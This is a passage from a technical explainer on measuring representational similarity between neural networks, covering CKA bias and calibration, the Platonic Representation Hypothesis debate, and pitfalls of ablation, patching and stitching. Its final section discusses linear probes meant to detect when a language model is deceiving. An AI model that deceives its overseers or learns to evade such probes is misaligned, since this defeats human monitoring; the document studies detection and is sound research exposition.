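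*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the inflation also affects related layers. Suppose each neuron in one layer has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the other. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.5², or 0.25. With 4,096 neurons in each layer and 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 for unrelated layers.

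Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1)

PR_X and PR_Y are the two layers' participation ratios, measured on the same n inputs without the correction for small samples. If both ratios are 20, chance CKA on 1,000 inputs is only 0.02. The number of neurons affects chance CKA only through the participation ratios. Chance CKA is higher for layers with higher participation ratios, so raw CKA scores for different layers or models are not directly comparable.

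Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) has a much lower chance level. For each input, there are n − 1 others that could be among its k nearest. If two layers are unrelated, each neighbour in one layer has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other, so the average overlap is

k / (n − 1)

With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is 0.0098. The number of neurons doesn't enter the formula.

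### Debiased CKA

Since the diagonal causes the inflation, one remedy is to leave it out. Set the diagonals of K and L to zero. Let r_i and s_i be the sums of row i in each table, and R and S the sums of all entries. Then compute

H(K, L) = Σ K_ij L_ij + RS / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2 / (n − 2)) Σ r_i s_i

Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). The second and third terms of H account for centring. The score averages exactly 0 over random pairings, so it is sometimes slightly negative.

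Kornblith and colleagues added this version to an update of their 2019 paper, but researchers kept publishing results that used the original. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show what can go wrong when inputs are scarce, as they usually are in neuroscience. They compared two image networks with brain recordings from people viewing the same pictures, using 720 pictures for functional MRI and 1,854 for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields.

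Ordinary CKA gave high scores even when random numbers replaced the brain data. It also rose from layer to layer in much the same way after the recordings were shuffled so that each picture was paired with the response to another, so the rise alone doesn't show that deeper layers are more brain-like. The correctly ordered data scored slightly higher than the shuffled data for MRI and the same for MEG. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the correctly ordered MRI data and about 0 for the correctly ordered MEG data, the shuffled data and the random data. Someone who had computed only ordinary CKA could have reported a match between the networks and the MEG recordings that this test doesn't support.

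### Searching over layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. This favours deeper models because they have more pairs. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the highest CKA between two unrelated models rose as the models grew from 2 layers to 128.

Chance affects similarity scores more when there are fewer inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, the standard deviation of debiased CKA over random pairings is √(2 / (n(n − 3))), which is 0.029 for 50 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,024. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. That is 0.09 with 50 inputs but less than 0.005 with 1,024 inputs. Because neighbouring layers resemble one another,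 there are fewer independent comparisons than pairs.

Searching for the most similar layer with ordinary CKA can mislead even when there are many inputs. Layers with high participation ratios have high chance levels of CKA, so the search tends to select them whether or not they have anything in common with the other model.

### Shuffling the pairing

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score:

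1. **Compute the number to be reported**, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. **Shuffle the inputs of one model**, so that a photograph of a cat might now go with the caption for a bridge. Use the same shuffle for every layer of that model.
3. **Recompute the same number**, including the search over layers.
4. **Repeat** with at least 200 different shuffles.
5. **Set the threshold.** Pool the observed score with the shuffled ones and sort them. For a 5% false-alarm rate with 200 shuffles, the threshold is the 191st smallest of the 201 values.
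6. **Rescale** the observed score to

(observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

and replace any negative result with 0.

If the highest CKA is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.81, the calibrated score is (0.85 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.21. A raw score at the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

In the example of neurons with a correlation of 0.5, the measured CKA is 0.853 and the chance level is 0.804. If the threshold equals the chance level, the calibrated score is 0.049/0.196, or 0.25, so the rescaling recovers the value that unlimited inputs would give.

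When the observed score is the highest across all pairs of layers, each baseline score from shuffled data must also be the highest across all pairs. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair separately and then took the highest result, the score for unrelated models still rose with the models' depth.

The false-alarm rate holds only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if the models were unrelated, any pairing of their inputs would be as likely as the actual one. Grouped inputs, such as several sentences from each document, violate this. If both models place sentences from the same document close together, the real pairing lines up their clusters, while an ordinary shuffle breaks that alignment. The models may then seem related even if they arrange the documents in unrelated ways. Researchers can instead shuffle whole documents, keeping each document's sentences together.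 They can also shuffle sentences only within each document, which tests for agreement beyond the grouping.

### Whether models converge

Calibrating similarity scores has reopened the question of whether capable models converge on the same representation of the world, as Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their main evidence came from giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. In better language models, the items' neighbours matched those in the vision models more closely.

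Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, and reported the score from the best pair of layers for each pairing. The table shows how strongly these scores correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
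| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but probably not on the overall arrangement of the inputs. Calibration weakened the evidence of a trend, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both CKA and mKNN, so there is still evidence that the models share something. Calibration also weakened the original case less than it may seem, because Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA and relied on mKNN, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave*.

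The result for debiased CKA is puzzling because calibration should hardly affect it. Its chance level is 0 for every layer and varies little with 1,024 inputs. When Shi and colleagues measured trends within families of language models, calibration changed the debiased CKA trend by at most 0.06.

#### Neighbours or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once. mKNN is local and records only which inputs are neighbours, whereas CKA is global and also depends on how far apart the inputs are. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global measure that records only which inputs are linked, not how far apart they are. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the least total length, and counts the links that two models'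 trees have in common.

This overlap also grew with model size after calibration. Across the 204 pairs of models, its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two models, each divided by a typical distance in that model. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 and 0.39 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, mKNN kept 39% of its original value and the tree overlap kept 35%. At τ = 0.01, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, but their increase with model size also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart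 those inputs are.

The evidence for the global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared, so the tree overlap mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1. The remaining shared links exceeded chance in at least 93% of pairs, but they could not establish that these links increase with model size.

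#### Trends that depend on the calibration

Shi and colleagues also question the finding that started the dispute. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and this may not be the pair that produced the observed score. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.30 and its highest chance level is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model's best CKA is 0.35, from a pair of layers whose chance level is also 0.10, but another pair has a chance level of 0.25. Its calibrated score is (0.35 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.13. The larger model therefore ranks below the smaller one, although it would score 0.28 if the threshold came from the layers that produced its best CKA.

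This test covered four families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster with model size than the highest chance level did. At fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept the same sign in all four families. Calibrating a maximum can therefore hide a trend present at individual layers.

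This doesn't establish that models converge globally. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. The trends can also depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. Without that limit, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

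#### Larger sets and better captions

An mKNN score can be far above chance and still indicate little agreement. Koepke and colleagues found each item's 10 nearest neighbours in ever larger collections. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The agreement expected by chance falls even faster, to less than one in a million, so 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, even though the models disagree about more than 99% of the neighbours.

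The reason is that nearest neighbours are closer in a larger collection. Among 1,024 items, the neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. Among millions, its neighbours in the vision model can be cars in the same pose, while the neighbours in the language model are captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not finer structure. On this view, the "local" agreement that remained after calibration was coarse, since 10 neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%.

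Agreement stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the collection. Shi and colleagues found the same and attribute the fall at fixed k at least partly to the change of scale. But in their experiments, mKNN between copies of a Pythia model trained from different random seeds barely fell as the collection grew, so the fall between vision and language models reflects a real difference in fine detail.

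Koepke and colleagues also reported that agreement no longer increased much with capability among more recent language models. The captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares 21 language models with a vision model on several datasets. The correlation between mKNN and the language models' MMLU scores was 0.46 with the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions, both before and after calibration. It was still 0.59 when a language model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so detail alone doesn't explain the difference. Agreement with the vision model did not correlate significantly with scores on mathematics problems.

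*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) identifies another way captions affect the score. Language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. Linear CKA is the similarity of the two models' scene representations, averaged over captions, multiplied by the combined reliability with which the models represent a scene. If the similarity is 0.6 and the combined reliability is 0.5, CKA is 0.3. A language model that raised the combined reliability to 0.8 would score 0.48 with the same similarity. Correcting for reliability changed the ranking of models.

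A score above chance is easier to interpret alongside scores for related models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reports an mKNN above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models on two datasets with good captions. This was higher than the score between the image and text halves of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but well below the score of about 0.5 between two vision models or two language models. The evidence so far supports partial agreement between vision and language models, mostly about broad categories, but it remains open whether their distances also converge.

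### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Shuffling removes every connection between two layers, including the trivial one that both received the same inputs. Shared inputs alone can make two random networks score far above the shuffled baseline, as results from Davari and colleagues' untrained image network suggest.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this shared influence before computing CKA. Let K₀ be the table of dot products between the raw inputs, such as the pixels of images. They find the multiple α of K₀ that best fits the layer's table K and subtract it:

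K′ = K − αK₀, where α = Σ K₀,ij K_ij / Σ K₀,ij²

If two images have a dot product of 10 in pixels and α is 0.5, the pixels account for a dot product of 5 in the layer, so the method subtracts 5 from the layer's actual dot product. It does the same subtraction for the other layer, adjusts both tables so that they have no negative eigenvalues, and then computes CKA.

They illustrated the problem with the first layer of a ResNet and 20 small photographs. Two copies of the network had a CKA of 0.99 after they added heavy random noise to the weights of each. A pretrained network and a version fine-tuned on similar photographs scored only 0.95. The correction lowered these scores to 0.43 and 0.72 respectively, which is a more plausible order. With only 20 images, chance may account for part of the 0.43.

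A larger test measured whether CKA could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the third and fourth blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified none of the trained pairs, while the corrected version identified all of them. Neither version identified any in deeper blocks.

Gröger and colleagues found that shuffling brought CKA to zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs. But their inputs were random noise, which, unlike photographs and sentences, contains few strong similarities for the networks to preserve.

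Subtracting the similarity between raw inputs can also remove meaningful agreement between networks. Two trained networks may each give photographs of the sea similar representations because the colour helps to classify them, and the subtraction discards this agreement along with trivial agreement. For text, researchers must also decide what counts as similarity between raw inputs.

**Untrained networks** provide a more direct baseline for claims about the effects of training. They should have the same architecture and inputs as the trained networks, and researchers should compare the same layers and token positions. Usama and Chang's untrained language models are an example. New random weights may differ in magnitude from trained ones, which can affect the score, so Cui and colleagues also made random networks by shuffling a pretrained network's weights, which preserves their overall distribution.

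### Dependence on the choice of inputs

Even with a suitable baseline, a similarity score applies only to the inputs used to compute it. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) computed linear CKA between 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another.

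How well similarities carried over from one dataset to another depended mostly on how the models were trained. They carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and less well among models trained to classify images or match them with text. Architecture and size mattered little. Scores varied most between datasets for pairs of models with middling average scores and least for pairs with very high or very low ones, so a middling CKA on one dataset is an especially poor guide to the CKA on another.

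The link between CKA and behaviour also depended on the dataset. On datasets from a single domain, such as photographs of flowers, models with similar activations tended to have similar accuracy. On more varied datasets the link's strength differed widely, and on specialised ones, such as medical images, the link was consistently weak. A claim that two models are similar in general should therefore be tested on at least two datasets, preferably of different kinds.

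Symmetry in the inputs can make equivalent networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give the example of four neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction θ, and its activation for a direction x is

ReLU(cos(x − θ))

The preferred directions are 90° apart, but the set can start at any angle φ. Suppose the inputs are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If φ is 0°, each input activates a single neuron, and the activation vectors for any two different inputs have a dot product of 0. If φ is 45°, each input activates two neurons at 0.71. Inputs 90° apart then share one active neuron, so their activation vectors have a dot product of 0.5. CKA between the two versions is only 0.82, although a weighted sum of the neurons recovers the direction exactly in both.

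They also showed that continued training can make the preferred directions drift, which changes the table of dot products while the network still performs the same task. Similar effects occurred in networks trained on images, where the symmetry is less obvious.

The two versions are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. Suppose the next layer has to separate 0° and 180° from 90° and 270° with a single weighted sum. It can do this at φ = 0°, because each input has its own neuron, but it cannot at φ = 45°, because the activations for 0° and 180° add up to the same vector as those for 90° and 270°. For that task, the lower CKA reflects a difference in what the next layer can compute.

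If the task respects the symmetry, researchers can apply that symmetry to one network's inputs and recompute the score. In the example, rotating one network's inputs by 45° makes the two tables of dot products identical and raises CKA from 0.82 to 1.

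## Checking a summary number against behaviour and interventions

A similarity score well above chance may still not reflect differences in what networks compute. One way to test this is to collect networks whose differences are already known and check whether the score ranks them correctly. Ding and colleagues ran a small version of this test when they deleted principal components from BERT and checked which scores changed.

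### Tests with a known answer

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) built *ReSi*, a benchmark of six such tests. They used it to evaluate 24 similarity measures across 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items).

Two of the tests use predictions from networks trained identically except for the random seed. Researchers check whether pairs with lower similarity scores also differ more in accuracy or in their individual outputs. The outputs are more informative because two networks that are each 90% accurate can still disagree on 20% of the inputs, if they make their mistakes on different ones.

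The other four tests use networks that researchers designed to differ:

| Test | What the score should detect |
|---|---|
| Random labels | Whether networks trained on correct, partly random or fully random labels |
| Shortcuts | How reliably an artificial clue in the training inputs gave away the label |
| Augmentation | How heavily researchers altered the training inputs |
| Layers | That neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones |

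In the first three, two networks from the same group should score as more similar than two from different groups. Suppose networks A₁ and A₂ rely on a shortcut and B₁ and B₂ don't. The A pair scores 0.90, the B pair scores 0.80, A₁ and B₁ score 0.85, and the other mixed pairs score at most 0.75. Comparing each network's same-group score with its two mixed scores gives eight comparisons. The same-group score is higher in seven of them, and the eighth fails because B₁ scores as more similar to A₁ than to B₂.

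No measure ranked first in every domain. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours as mKNN does, ranked first for vision.

A similarity measure with a good average rank can still fail particular tests. On the shortcut test, CKA separated the groups perfectly for one image network and one graph network, scoring 1.00, but it scored only 0.38 for BERT models trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, where neighbour-based measures scored 0.64. Preprocessing also affected the results. For the graph network, the correlation between Procrustes similarity and output similarity was 0.63 when researchers first scaled both layers to the same overall size, and −0.18 when they didn't.

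The benchmark compares networks only at their last hidden layer, except in the test on layers. Its designers acknowledge that they cannot fully control what networks learn, so two networks in the same group may work differently inside.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 image datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations and measured how closely the classifiers' answers and errors agreed. The table shows how well each similarity measure tracked that agreement across pairs of models.

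| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Linear predictivity measures how well linear regression predicts one model's activations from another's. It separated trained from untrained models by only 0.55 standard deviations on average, compared with 3.73 for Procrustes. This is probably because regression is flexible enough to predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's.

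These correlations probably overstate how well CKA and Procrustes detect subtle differences. The 19 models included untrained ones, so a measure could score well just by telling those apart from the rest. In ReSi's example results for ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their seed, the correlation with output differences was 0.30 for CKA and 0.24 for Procrustes. Both measures are reasonable for detecting large differences between vision models, but they can't replace comparing the outputs.

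### Where geometry agreed with other evidence

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Researchers often take structurally different circuits as evidence of different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference with a copying task in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common words, and added a mixed control condition. An automated method then extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models by removing connections that barely affected the output.

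Most of the variation between circuits was noise. The circuits looked specialised because, in the largest model, only 15% of all the connections found occurred in every condition. But two circuits extracted for the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, only slightly more than the 36.6% shared by circuits for different bands.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started from the connections common to all conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the supposedly specialised connections helped almost as much on the other bands. The researchers also copied activations from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. Copying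 within a band worked no better than copying between bands.

The CKA results were also consistent with the bands sharing a mechanism. When the researchers restricted a model to one of its circuits, its activations had a median CKA of at least 0.93 with those of the full model. But this compares a circuit with its model rather than one band with another, so the interventions are much stronger evidence.

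The same procedure can detect real specialisation. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests could still miss specialisation inside a component, because they cover only the connections between components.

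CKA can also predict how models behave together. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) paired 23 language models in all 276 combinations, including each model with itself. The pairs played four cooperation games and did four creative tasks. In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner guessed the secret word. Predicted correct guesses were about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. More similar pairs also produced less varied creative work, with no clear change in quality.

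The link remained after the researchers accounted for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size. It also held with debiased CKA, so CKA's high chance levels don't explain it. The exception was a game in which each player tries to name two-thirds of the average of both players' numbers. In that game, the difference between the models' choices explained the scores, and CKA added nothing significant.

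The study did not intervene on activations, so it doesn't show that similar activations cause cooperation. Overlapping training data, for example, could produce both the similarity and the cooperation. CKA may still help someone choose which models to pair, since that only requires it to predict cooperation reliably.

### How ablation can mislead

Ablation can put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. For example, a neuron might output 10 for every input, while the next layer subtracts 10 to compensate. The neuron carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero shifts the next layer's sum by −10 and could change every answer. Replacing the neuron's output with its average, which is also 10, changes nothing.

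The results of Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on what replaced the activations in removed connections. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, adding one band's connections to the common ones raised accuracy on that band by 0.450 when the removed connections carried activations from another prompt. The gain was 0.361 with averages and 0.001 with zeros. Using zeros left the model barely able to do the task. Across the five models, connections helped their own band slightly more than other bands, by 0.016 to 0.029. This advantage was statistically significant only with activations from another prompt, so it may be a product of the method.

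A network can also compensate for what researchers remove. If either of two attention heads can supply the answer, removing one does not change the answer, even though the model may normally use both. McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed important heads, other heads contributed more. Removing components in groups as well as one at a time helps detect such backups.

### How patching can mislead

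To patch along a single direction v of length 1, a researcher changes the activations h from one input to match those from another input, h′, along that direction only:

h ← h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

If the output changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the network represents the property along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show why this can be wrong with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

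y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first neuron varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

The inputs 1 and 5 have activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second into the first along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the activations is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched activations are therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. The patch produces this output without changing the third neuron, which is the one the network uses on the original inputs. Instead, the difference in the first neuron activates the second, which is 0 for both inputs.

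Patching both of the first two neurons completely exposes the problem. The activations become (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that named the two people in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. They used an optimiser to find the most effective direction to patch in each of two places: the residual stream and an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for this task.

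| Activations patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All | −8% | 124% |
| Best direction | 47% | 141% |
| Best direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

Removing the ignored part took away most of the direction's effect in the MLP, as the dormant-pathway explanation predicts, but very little of its effect in the residual stream. MLPs are especially prone to this problem because their output weights ignore many directions. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so its output weights ignore at least 2,304 dimensions.

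*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching the residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, so a larger effect than the whole component's does not prove an illusion. Checking for unusually large activations can't identify an illusion either, because patching along a direction never changes the activations by more than the natural difference between the two inputs. In the example above, the change has length 2.8 and the natural difference has length 5.7.

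Researchers also disagree about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that such effects can still be meaningful. In the three-neuron network, rotating the hidden layer can make the misleading direction take the place of the genuine one, so the distinction between them depends on the choice of axes. The distinction is less arbitrary in GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

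### How stitching can mislead

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple layer, and train only that layer. If the stitched network is as accurate as the second network, they often conclude that the two networks hold similar information.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that stitching can succeed even when the networks have no relevant information in common. They used a receiver trained to recognise handwritten digits in grey images, which it did with 99.0% accuracy, and a sender trained only on plain coloured images, one colour for each of ten classes. When they trained and tested the stitch on the coloured images, the combined network was 100% accurate, although none of them contained a digit.

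The stitch only has to move each of the sender's ten clusters to where the receiver outputs the matching class. If red stands for class 0, the stitch can map the activations for red images to a region the receiver classifies as 0. Stitching also worked with clusters of random noise.

These experiments used a different task from the receiver's original one, which made them more permissive than ordinary stitching. But Smith and colleagues found a similar problem when they stitched on images in which colour and digit always matched. A sender that had learned to classify by colour was compatible with a receiver that had learned to classify by shape. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already found that late layers of small ResNets could be stitched into much earlier ones with high accuracy.

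A failed stitch is also inconclusive, because training may not have found a good mapping. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a version that also tests which changes to the input each network ignores. This version was better than standard stitching at distinguishing networks that relied on different cues. A simpler check is to test the sender and receiver separately on images where colour and digit conflict, which shows directly which cue each one uses.

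### One algorithm or two?

Modular addition is arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. One network had standard attention, and the other had constant attention, which doesn't depend on the input. In both networks, the input vectors for the numbers lay around circles, so someone who looked only at this geometry might have concluded that the networks added the same way.

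Zhong and colleagues argued that the networks used two different algorithms. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

- **The clock** adds the angles. The sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two inputs.
- **The pizza** averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°. The average of two opposite points, such as 1 and 7, is the centre, which has no angle, so the method fails for them.

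The two algorithms predict different scores for a candidate answer c. With w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the clock's score is

cos(w(a + b − c))

and the pizza's is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as a and b move towards opposite sides of the circle. Networks use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so one circle can compensate where another fails.

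In one of three tests of these predictions, Zhong and colleagues measured how the output responded to small changes in each of the two input vectors. An algorithm that starts by averaging treats both inputs alike, so the two responses should be identical. The average cosine between the responses was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with standard attention. The cosine was useful here because it compared effects on the output rather than activations.

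They also found that the score for the correct answer depended strongly on a − b only with constant attention. Finally, they removed all but one circle from the input vectors. Accuracy then fell to zero at certain values of a − b with constant attention, but did not depend on a − b with standard attention.

Later analyses dispute how different the networks are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of one method. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and combining the groups identifies the correct one.

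In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the MLP's neurons by circle and looked at the values going into the ReLU. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of a group's variance, and the values formed the same disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together.

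They also proved that the clock's circle cannot appear at this stage if each neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

and the shifts φ and φ′ vary across neurons in the same way. The neurons then form a disc if the two shifts are always equal, and otherwise a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They conclude that the clock doesn't arise in practice and that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm.

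This is good evidence against the original account of the standard-attention network, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remain. The argument for a single algorithm also relies partly on variance explained, and the unexplained 1% could matter. To test this, one could delete that 1% from the standard-attention network and measure its responses to the two inputs again. For now, the two networks seem to share a general method but differ in how they carry it out, so whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is.

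### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with cheap checks, since they may already refute the claim.

1. **Compare outputs** input by input, including on inputs unlike the training data. This takes one pass through each network.
2. **Ablate** the component or direction. Use at least two kinds of replacement, and compare with a random removal of the same size. Each variant takes another pass.
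3. **Patch** activations between inputs, starting with whole components. Searching for a direction costs more because it requires training.
4. **Test the score on networks with known differences**, as ReSi does. This usually means training several networks for each group, though ReSi's are public.
5. **Work out the mechanism.** Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract their circuits, and even small networks that do modular addition remain in dispute.

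Agreement between checks is stronger evidence when they don't share a weakness. A stitch and a fitted direction can both succeed just because they were trained to produce the right answer, so their agreement adds little. Agreement between an ablation and a patch of the whole component adds more, because neither is trained.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity, different outputs | The score gives little weight to a difference that matters | Reject the claim that the networks do the same thing |
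| Low similarity, same outputs | Different mechanisms, or one mechanism with different irrelevant activity | Try unfamiliar inputs, then compare the effects of interventions |
| Removing a component has no effect, but patching it does | Another component compensates | Remove components in groups |
| Patching a direction works, but patching the whole component doesn't | A dormant pathway, or effects that cancel within the component | Remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore, and patch again |
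| Kinds of ablation disagree | One of them puts the network into an abnormal state | Check whether the network can still do the task at all |
| All checks agree | The claim holds for the inputs and level of detail tested | Repeat on new inputs before making a broader claim |

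## Using these numbers in a safety claim

Someone who says "this probe detects when the model is deceiving" may mean only that the probe's score reliably rises when the model deceives, in the situations where people will use it. A probe can do this by measuring anything that reliably accompanies deception in those situations. They may also mean that the probe reveals what the model believes or intends, which requires much more evidence.

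*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several tools for auditing a model. The strong hope is that it could support a statement such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal G", which a developer could use to argue that the model is safe.

### One probe or many

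Several groups have built on a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained to tell from a model's activations whether it had been told to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers supplied the same factual statement as the model's response in both cases, so the probe couldn't rely on the statement's wording.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma 2 9B. The probe built with the original instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative improved on that by 0.032. They also built a set of probes aimed at specific types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best of these for each dataset improved on the original average by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper estimate, because they chose each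 probe by its results on the same dataset. On synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception in advance, probes matched to that type often beat the original one.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, training facts, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and 71.0% when they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude that the probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But these percentages measure only how much performance depends on the instructions. They would also be high if the probes tracked something else that the instructions change, such as whether the model is playing a role.

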